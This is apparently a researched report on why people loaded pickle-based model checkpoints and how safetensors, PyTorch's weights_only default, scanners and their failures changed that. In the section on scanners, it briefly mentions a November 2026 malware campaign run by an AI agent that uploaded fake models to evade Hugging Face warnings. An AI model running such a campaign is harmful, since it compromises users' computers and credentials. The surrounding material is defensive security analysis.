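Suppose that inspecting a model by hand takes five minutes and always works. Inspecting all 50 would take about 4.2 hours, which is worthwhile only if one infection costs more than

4.2 / 0.0006 = 7,000 hours,

or about three and a half years of full-time work. Most infections cost much less than that, so skipping the inspection looks sensible. However, an automatic check that takes one second per model would pay for itself if an infection cost more than about 23 hours, and replacing stolen passwords and rebuilding a computer could easily take that long. The rarity of attacks can justify not reading files by hand, but it is a poor reason to do without a cheap automatic check.

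The four explanations differ in what users believed, and so in what should have made them more careful.

| Explanation | What the user believes | What should make the user more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Open-science habit | the author is a colleague with a reputation to lose | an anonymous author |
| Only numbers | the file can't do anything | learning how pickle works |
| Package trust | the file may run code, as any package does | signs that other developers avoid the model |
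| Rare attacks | the file may run code, but hardly anyone abuses this | news of attacks, or valuable data on the computer |

### Did people know that a checkpoint could run code?

Researchers who used pickle knew they were using it. The script for Lasagne's copy of VGG-16 calls `pickle.load`, and many researchers saved their own work with pickle every day. Opening your own pickle is safe, and after doing it hundreds of times a person is likely to think of pickle as a way to store data, even when the same command opens a stranger's file. This is an inference about how people learned, but it would explain how someone could use pickle for years without thinking of it as a way to run code.

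Security specialists already understood the danger. In March 2021, Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* explained it and reported that none of the machine learning libraries the firm had inspected limited which functions a pickle could call.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes the danger as "widely known in the computer security world" but "not common knowledge in the broader ML community". The audit, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues' *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, is dated May 3, 2023, more than two years after the Trail of Bits article. The organizations behind the audit were promoting a safer format and had a reason to stress the need for it. Still, they were describing their own field, and nothing in the evidence from those years contradicts them.

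In a later survey, Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners four short programs that loaded a shared model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. They asked the practitioners to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each program, and to say what worried them. They did not mention that the study was about security because they wanted natural answers.

| Program | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run code |
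|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

A malicious model can run code in Keras with `safe_mode=False` and in PyTorch with `weights_only=False`. But at least 16 people worried about this with Keras and not with PyTorch, most likely because of the settings' names. Anyone can guess from `safe_mode=False` that something is unsafe, while `weights_only=False` means little to someone who doesn't know what else a checkpoint can contain.

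These 16 people's answers fit the idea that many people didn't know about pickle. The answers are hard to explain by trust in packages or a belief that attacks are rare, because either should have made these people react to both programs in the same way. The survey appeared in 2025, after years of warnings, and nine of the 53 respondents worked mainly in cybersecurity, so ignorance of pickle was probably more common in 2019.

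The figures are also limited because the researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts. The question was about worries, so the other 25 people may have known that the PyTorch program could run code but not minded. Digregorio and colleagues also did not vary who had made the model, so the survey can't test whether people trust scientists more than strangers.

The NeurIPS checklists have no question about file safety, but this doesn't favor any one of the explanations. People would have left the question out whether they thought of models as colleagues' results, tables of numbers, ordinary software or very unlikely to be malicious.

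### Engineers who trusted popular models

Company engineers are a better test because they had less reason to share academic norms. The 12 Hugging Face users whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed were engineers, technical leads and a data scientist at technology companies of various sizes. They trusted popular models and those from large companies.

One user called the models on Hugging Face "plug and play". Others did not think the scripts that came with models on GitHub were worth much time to understand. One wanted to know that someone was maintaining a model and would help with bugs, because "you are relying on someone else". Users who preferred models from companies such as Google and Meta said the data were clean and the models were easy to fine-tune. Software developers give similar reasons for choosing a package. Nobody in the published quotations calls a model safe because a scientist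 released it.

The interviews suggest that engineers' trust in shared models came more from their habits with software packages than from open science. However, Jiang and colleagues based their questions about popularity, maintenance and quality on package registries, which may have encouraged such answers. Some of the engineers also looked for designs in research papers, so they had some contact with academic habits.

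### How models differ from packages

Jiang and colleagues describe model hubs as imitations of package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. On all of them, people can upload their work under an account and others can fetch it by name. When PyTorch announced its Hub, it promised that loading a model would be even easier than installing a package, taking one command "without the need to install a wheel" (a file that contains a Python package).

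Developers have kept installing software packages despite serious attacks. In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with more than a million downloads a week, handed it over to a volunteer who had offered to help. The new maintainer added code to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program, and the attack was widely reported. People can evidently get used to running strangers' code without any scientific tradition encouraging it, even when they know about attacks.

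But model users did not carry over all the habits of package users. A JavaScript project normally has a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package, and the command `npm audit` compares those versions with a list of known flaws. On Hugging Face, users have to pin versions themselves. If people had thought of models as packages, more of them might have missed these protections and asked for them. (On the other hand, npm creates the lock file automatically, so its use may show only that npm has better defaults.)

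A package is also easier to inspect than a model because a developer can read its source code, although the published package may not match the public source. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that could not reproduce 38% of the npm package versions it examined. Reading a model's weights doesn't help, because they are just numbers, but tools can list the functions that a pickle calls.

Researchers' trust in software packages is hard to separate from their open-science habits. Open-source programmers, like scientists, put their names on their work and thank people for sharing. A doctoral student who posted a model on GitHub in 2015 was taking part in both traditions and may not have distinguished between them.

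### Hobbyists and Stable Diffusion

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI publicly released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Many of the people who downloaded them were hobbyists who wanted to make pictures at home. They had no scientific careers to protect and often used pseudonyms. If trust in models depended on named authors with reputations, these users should have been more careful than researchers from the start.

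*Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022) was a popular program for running the model. A surviving copy of its README has a date beside each line, starting on the day of the release. In a line from September 18, the developers told Windows users to put a file called `model.ckpt` in the `models` folder. This kind of `.ckpt` file is a PyTorch pickle, but the README doesn't warn about pickles. The developers may have put a warning on the separate wiki where the README sends readers for the download address.

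The developers took precautions against other dangers. They told users to start the program without administrator rights, and they let users run Python code typed into the interface only if the program had been started with the option `--allow-code`. Loading a checkpoint could also run Python but needed no such option, apparently because the developers thought of checkpoints as data.

The README credits "an Anonymous user" who had posted the first version of the interface on 4chan, a web forum. So hobbyists were willing to run a program that came partly from an anonymous person. They might have trusted the original weights because of the university researchers and the company behind them, but that reason would not apply to the many altered versions that other hobbyists made. By October the program could merge up to three checkpoints into one, and someone who merged checkpoints might not have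 known who made all of them.

Users began to worry within about three months. On November 4, the web UI's developers credited RyotaK for "Security advice", without saying what it was about. A clearer sign is a program that scans Stable Diffusion checkpoints for malicious pickles. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Pickle Scanner GUI*, its author created the repository on November 22, 92 days after the release. The first warnings probably came earlier, since people seldom write a scanner before hearing of the danger.

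The web UI's developers also built in a check that reads a checkpoint's pickle with a restricted interpreter before loading it. In one surviving copy of the code, this interpreter accepts 20 names, most of them for functions and types that rebuild arrays. If the pickle names anything else, such as `os.system`, the program doesn't load the file. If the pickle passes, PyTorch's ordinary reader loads it. The check replaces PyTorch's loading function throughout the program, so users got it without doing anything. One programmer thought even this was too lenient and wrote a replacement that loads safetensors copies instead.

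The check could not distinguish an attack from an unusual but harmless file, and its warnings confused some users. In *Error Message in Automatic WebUI*, AM1917 quoted the warning that a file "may be malicious" and called it very strange, because the same routine had worked with other models. The message also included the option for turning off the check, which made it easy for frustrated users to bypass.

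### "Basically just data"

Antivirus alerts led some hobbyists to explain what they thought a checkpoint was. In *Ethical issue(s)*, YoungMasterFromSect warned that an antivirus program had found a Trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) in two files from the "data folder" of a checkpoint. Someone who appears to be the model's owner replied that a checkpoint "is basically just data" and that nothing ever executes it directly. They offered to look into the alert but could not think of a reason for it.

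The owner was probably right about those two files. The `data` folder of a PyTorch checkpoint holds only raw numbers, and the pickle is outside it. A false alarm is also quite likely with files this large. A Stable Diffusion checkpoint is about four billion bytes, and there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-byte sequences. If the bytes were random, any given sequence would appear about once by chance. Antivirus programs search for longer patterns, but for a great many of them.

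As a general rule, though, the owner's answer was wrong because it didn't account for the pickle file, which can run code when loaded. The answer is the clearest example of the belief that model files hold only numbers, and it came from someone who published models.

Another user, GoddessFreya13, reported an alert with the same name, Trojan:Win32/Sirefef!cfg, in *Converting the ckpt files into safetensor is a good idea*. The user had downloaded a model from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and the copy on Hugging Face triggered the same alert. The user asked the model's author to convert it to safetensors, which was good advice because conversion would have removed any hidden function calls. But Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* explains that a safetensors file contains exactly the same weights. If the antivirus program had flagged a pattern in the weights, it could have flagged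 the converted file too.

Neither discussion has a date, and a few forum posts can't show what most hobbyists believed. The more useful dated evidence shows that hobbyists loaded checkpoints freely at first, so people did this without belonging to a scientific community. Within months they built scanners and a default check, and the records describe no confirmed attack that might have prompted them. One would expect this if they had thought the files were harmless and then learned otherwise.

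The case also gives the open-science argument some support. The web UI's developers turned their check on by default, while PyTorch's developers left their restricted reader off by default for years. Researchers who knew the people who made the models they used may have felt less need for a check. But hobbyists started later, when warnings were easier to find, and the web UI's developers had far less existing software to break.

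### What the developers assumed

The people who built the frameworks and hubs knew that loading a pickle file could run code. When PyTorch's developers introduced a restricted reader, they wrote in the accompanying note, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, that it dealt with a "security issue" that allowed "arbitrary code execution", but they left the new option off by default.

Researchers seem to have assumed that users would load models only from people they trusted. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user asked how to fix a flaw in the restricted reader without installing a newer version of PyTorch. Someone replied that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!" That advice is sound within a laboratory, but on a hub with millions of repositories, most users don't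 know most of the authors.

Hugging Face also advised users to load models from people and organizations they trusted. The first example in its guide to pickle scanning, written while safetensors was still an experiment, is a pickle containing the words "data I want to share with a friend". In the guide, the company advises "Don't use pickle" but concedes that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon", because agreeing on a new format would take time. It makes users responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

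Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) provides the most direct support for the idea that people knowingly accepted a small risk. In it, the company calls the danger of pickle "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding", and adds that it would become unacceptable as sharing grew. *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, by the software company Splunk, supports the idea that attacks were uncommon. Splunk found pickled code in more than 80% of the models it examined, but estimated that under 1% of pickle files contained anything a scanner would flag as risky.

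But Hugging Face wrote its account years later, after it had developed the safer format. In 2023, the company and its partners had written that most people in machine learning did not know about the danger, so most could not have knowingly accepted it. If anyone weighed the risk and accepted it, it was mostly the developers, who did so on behalf of their users.

### How much each explanation accounts for

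The main reason ordinary users felt safe loading shared checkpoints was probably their belief that model files held only numbers. That belief was correct for the early formats, and people had no obvious occasion to revise it when they moved to PyTorch. This is a judgment based on indirect evidence, because nobody appears to have surveyed researchers before 2020 about why they loaded shared checkpoints.

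This belief can't explain the behavior of people who knew better. Package trust more likely explains why company engineers and experienced programmers loaded models. Someone who installs strangers' software every day may learn that a checkpoint can run code and still see nothing unusual in it. Habit and lack of time also matter. Kellas and colleagues link the continued use of pickle partly to people's familiarity with PyTorch. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that most developers ignored automatic offers to convert their models to safetensors. Converting a model mainly benefits other people, since its author has little to fear from their own pickle.

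The rarity of attacks better explains why people stayed confident that loading models was safe than how they became confident. Few users ever encountered a malicious model, so they seldom had a experience that would change their minds. They were right that any one file was unlikely to harm them, but before 2022 they had no good evidence for this.

Open-science habits probably mattered most among academic researchers in the 2010s, when a model's users often knew its authors by name. These habits help explain why so many models were available to download, and why reviewers asked whether a model was accurate but not whether it was safe to open. That the habits also made people feel safe is an inference, and the engineers and hobbyists felt safe without them. Researchers could test the link by offering practitioners the same checkpoint under the name of a university, a company or an anonymous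 account, and recording who inspected it before loading.

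## How far have safer formats and defaults changed the habit?

Since 2022, Hugging Face and PyTorch's developers have mostly tried to stop model files from running strangers' code when loaded, which can protect users even if they are no more careful than before. Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that contains no executable code, and offered to convert old models to it. PyTorch's developers restricted what a pickle can do while it loads. Most popular new models now come without pickle files, but many older ones still have them. There is little sign that users inspect models more than they used to.

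### What safetensors leaves out

Unlike a pickle reader, a program that loads safetensors never calls a function named in the file. It reads the header, which Hugging Face limits to 100 megabytes, and copies the numbers that the header describes. It loads an array named `os.system` like any other array. If an attacker puts that name where the number type should be, the program stops with an error because it accepts only a short fixed list of types.

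Safetensors can't store a model's architecture or other Python objects. Researchers often save such objects along with the weights during training so that they can resume later. With safetensors, they have to keep those objects in a separate file.

Models also load faster from safetensors files. A program can read one array without reading the rest of the file, which helps when several processors each need part of a large model. EleutherAI reported that loading was around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and that the same file worked in PyTorch and TensorFlow. These advantages probably persuaded some people who didn't care about security to adopt the format. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues found, a developer wrote that the point of safetensors was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the loading speed. The format's spread is therefore poor evidence that people have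 become more worried about malicious files.

### Offering to convert old models

Hugging Face built a tool that reads a model's PyTorch file, saves the same weights in the safetensors format, and proposes adding the new file to the repository. Anyone can request this for any public model, so owners may receive proposals they never asked for.

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that people had created before safetensors was released in September 2022 and were still changing in 2024. Two of them, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), had safetensors files within six days, added by someone who had also worked on the format. Wider adoption started in 2023 and continued in 2024, but PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common in these repositories in August 2024.

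Of 4,889 commits that affected model files, 418 added safetensors, and 95.7% of those accepted a proposal from the conversion tool:

418 × 0.957 ≈ 400.

Owners of older models rarely added safetensors without the tool, which accounted for all but about 18 of the additions. The sample may exaggerate the tool's importance, because accepting one of its proposals in 2024 counted as a change that year and could have put a repository in the sample. It also leaves out newer models, which could use safetensors from the start.

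Most owners didn't accept the tool's proposals either. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of them, and 83.5% were still open. Owners had accepted 13.9%, or about 6,100. The acceptance rate was 93% for proposals that Hugging Face's staff had made. The overall rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, even though owners had less time to respond to the later proposals. Some owners may never have seen the proposals or may have stopped using the site, so an open proposal doesn't mean that the owner objected.

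Some of those who did respond had practical worries. Casey and colleagues read the 27 proposals with at least two comments from people, and found that many commenters wanted to test the new file first. Some reported files that crashed or gave worse results. One converted model produced the original model's output instead of the refined version's. Casey and colleagues suggest that the format might damage some models, but mistakes in conversion seem more likely, since safetensors stores the same numbers. For example, conversion can go wrong when two layers share one array, as they sometimes do, because PyTorch and safetensors handle this differently.

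Of the converted repositories, 98.7% kept the old PyTorch pickle file. This helps people with older software, but anyone whose program loads the pickle is no safer. The conversion tool also had to open pickles. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could exploit this to take over Hugging Face's conversion service.

### PyTorch's restricted reader

PyTorch's developers added a `weights_only` setting to `torch.load` in late 2022. When it is on, PyTorch uses a restricted pickle reader that, according to the documentation, can import only functions and classes on a permitted list. If a file refers to anything else, such as `os.system`, loading stops with an error.

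The setting was off by default for more than two years. Starting with version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that this would change. On November 4, 2024, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the setting was now on by default in the nightly builds, which are daily test versions. Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, but most people install stable releases, which got the new default with version 2.6 on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

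The announcement mentions an attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which an intern sabotaged training partly by putting harmful code into checkpoints. So the restriction can also protect people from colleagues, whose files they have less reason to suspect than a stranger's.

Plain state dicts still load, but checkpoints that store the whole model as a Python object now fail, as do some files that contain NumPy arrays. The error message includes instructions for permitting particular classes or functions by name, and users can also turn off the restriction with `weights_only=False`.

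The restricted reader has had its own bugs. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* describes a critical one that let a malicious file run code even with the setting on. Users had to update PyTorch to be safe. PyTorch's developers changed only how it reads files, so its save function still writes pickles. In April 2026, when safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, Hugging Face said it was working with the PyTorch team on using the format in PyTorch itself.

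### How much pickle was left in 2025?

Kellas and colleagues measured file formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last count, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files. Repositories with models only in pickle format had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

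According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), downloads of repositories with pickles rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over about two years. The whole hub was growing, so this doesn't show that people were turning to pickle. The number of repositories in the study rose sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661, while pickle downloads rose about fourfold. Of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads, 1.7 billion were from repositories that also had safetensors files, which Transformers users normally get when both formats are available. The other 400 million are therefore a better guide to how often people loaded pickles, though they include downloads by automatic programs.

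Kellas and colleagues estimated how many of these models PyTorch's restricted reader would reject by listing the functions and classes named in the files of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. They were able to examine 1,426, of which 219 (15.4%) had at least one model file that the reader would reject. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The share of unusable models may be smaller, because some pickles contain only training settings, which aren't needed to run the model.

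They also tried to load 252 harmless models made with 16 software libraries. The table compares PyTorch's restricted reader with their own loader, PickleBall, which works out from a library's source code what its models need and permits only that.

| Library | Purpose | Models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted reader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | text | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | speech | 14 | 0 | 10 |
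| YOLOv5 | objects in images | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | objects in images | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| 12 others | various | 157 | 157 | 155 |

Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models in the test. PyTorch's reader rejected every model from four of the libraries and none from the other twelve, so whether the new default causes trouble depends largely on the library someone uses.

### Why libraries switch the protection off

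One of the flair models in the study finds names in English text and has been downloaded more than a million times. Its file contains objects that aren't on PyTorch's list of permitted types, so flair's loading function turns the restriction off. People who follow the model's instructions call that function, so they don't see the setting. Kellas and colleagues blame convenience and pressure from users for this.

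People whose programs had stopped working proposed similar fixes to other projects. vviitani-amd proposed adding `weights_only=False` to Meta's fairseq research code so that it would work as it had before PyTorch 2.6. aiknownc proposed the same for AudioGen, which generates sounds, after its models failed to load. The proposal added the setting to every loading call except one that already had the restriction on.

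Maintainers may accept such a change because users complain as soon as a model fails to load, but few will ever complain about an attack. The official models are also probably safe, since they come from the people who wrote the library. But `weights_only=False` applies to any file the function opens, including a version that a stranger fine-tuned and uploaded.

Maintainers could instead permit only the classes that their models need. This takes more work, and it isn't always safe. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some YOLO models need `getattr`. Attackers can use this look-up function to reach other functions that aren't permitted. It would be better for maintainers to republish their models as plain weights, so that the library can turn the restriction back on.

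### New models in 2026

Qin and colleagues checked for pickles in 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickles. These included models from IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Pickle was once the usual format, but more than nine in ten popular new repositories now contain no pickle files, which is a large change. The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% doesn't measure one year's change, though, because Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories of every age, and most of the older pickle files are still there. The newer group may also contain more GGUF copies of language models, which don't use pickle.

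The Transformers library is probably responsible for much of the shift to safer formats. In 2023 its developers planned to make it save models as safetensors by default, once enough users had software that could read them. With that default, researchers who use the library can publish a safer file without thinking about security.

Hugging Face's own figure is less helpful because it is probably imprecise. In April 2026 the company called safetensors the default format on its hub and said that "tens of thousands of models" used it. The hub had 2.7 million models that month, according to *PickleFuzzer*, so even 100,000 would be less than 4%.

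### What a scan can promise

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them with the results. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in the 929 repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the other 685 had no valid result. Users who see a "caution" label on about a third of scanned files, and never come to harm, will probably learn to ignore it.

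The "unsafe" label was no more reliable. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 files with that label as harmless. They also ran Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, on the 685 files without a result, and it wrongly flagged 156 (22.8%).

Their own scanner, DITTO, considers how a file uses each function as well as which functions it names. In their tests it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Suppose it did as well on a million models, of which 444 were malicious, the rate Ali and Case found when they included proofs of concept. It would flag all 444, along with about

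0.007 × 999,556 ≈ 7,000

harmless ones. Only about 6% of its warnings would be correct, so someone would still have to examine each flagged file.

Scanners also miss attacks. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, the scanner ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious models, and another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40. Some attackers pack a pickle so that the framework can find it but the scanner can't. Other attackers don't need a pickle. In the campaign run by an AI agent in November 2026, the second fake model had no weights, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

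A scan can therefore catch known attacks and help a hub remove them sooner, but a file without a warning isn't necessarily safe. The developers of safetensors wrote in 2023 that the best they could do with existing PyTorch files was to flag suspicious ones.

### When the safeguard failed

Safer weights files don't protect users from code in a model's repository. For that, Hugging Face's users rely on the `trust_remote_code` setting, but in 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass it.

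Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code when someone loaded the model in the ordinary way. The flaw affected versions released from August 29, 2025 until the fix on March 4, 2026, but only on computers that had the optional kernels package. Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that this package is common on machines with GPUs.

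In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get code past the check (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). Hugging Face had fixed this on May 1 by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

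A less serious flaw was still unfixed in September. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), one function in Transformers saved a repository's Python file to the user's computer before asking permission. If the user refused, the function didn't run the file but left it on the computer, where a later load might use it.

People who had left `trust_remote_code` off made the right choice but were still exposed. They could have protected themselves by loading unfamiliar models in an isolated environment, but few people do that when a setting is supposed to stop code from running.

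### Warnings, conversion and defaults

A warning doesn't break existing code, but it works only if users read it and act. PyTorch warned about the change to `torch.load` for two versions, yet people were still proposing fixes to fairseq and AudioGen for code that failed under version 2.6. PyTorch Hub's developers kept its warning for almost four years before replacing it with a question to the user.

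Converting models to a safer format leaves users with less to do, because one owner can make a model safer for everyone who downloads it. But owners gain little themselves, and only about one in seven conversion proposals succeeded. Hugging Face could make conversion more effective by concentrating on the most popular pickle-only models and testing those conversions by hand.

Changing a default affects even people who never read warnings or answer proposals. Changing the default for saving is the least disruptive, because every old file still loads, and it has probably done the most to change what honest authors publish. It does not stop attackers, who can choose any format. Only a restriction on loading can stop a malicious pickle, but it also breaks old files.

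The two defaults work best together. As more honest authors publish safetensors, fewer people need to open pickles, so refusing them causes less trouble. A library could eventually refuse all pickles unless the user asks for one, which would have been impractical in 2022.

### The cost to old checkpoints

PyTorch's restriction refuses far more harmless files than malicious ones. Kellas and colleagues found problems in 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, while Ali and Case found about 12 real attacks per million new uploads. If both rates applied to the same set of models, the reader would refuse about

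0.154 / 0.000012 ≈ 13,000

harmless repositories for every real attack it blocked. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two studies looked at different models, and pickles are more likely than other files to contain this kind of attack.

The new default still seems well worth the inconvenience for most users, because refusing a harmless file does much less harm than loading a malicious one. When PyTorch refuses a harmless file, the user sees a message with instructions, and a library's maintainers can often fix the problem once for all of their users. A successful attack may go unnoticed until someone has used the stolen passwords. The other 85% of these repositories get the protection without anyone having to do anything.

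The safer default causes more trouble for people who want to reproduce old papers. Suppose a researcher saved a whole model as a Python object in 2019 and has since left the field. The paper's script calls `torch.load`, which now stops with an error. Someone who knows PyTorch can fix this in a minute, but a student may conclude that the checkpoint is broken. Installing a 2019 version of PyTorch may solve the problem, but it also removes the protection.

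Many of these checkpoints were already fragile before the default changed. A pickle stores a class by name, so it can fail to load if the library's developers later rename or remove that class. Kellas and colleagues found a PyAnnote model that needs a class the library now keeps only for compatibility with old files.

A reader who wants to rescue an old checkpoint can open it with the restriction off, on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no network connection. They can then save the weights as safetensors and check that both versions give the same outputs on the same inputs. The new file's checksum won't match the one the author published, so it makes sense to keep the original too. Later readers can use the converted copy, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the conversion from the original.
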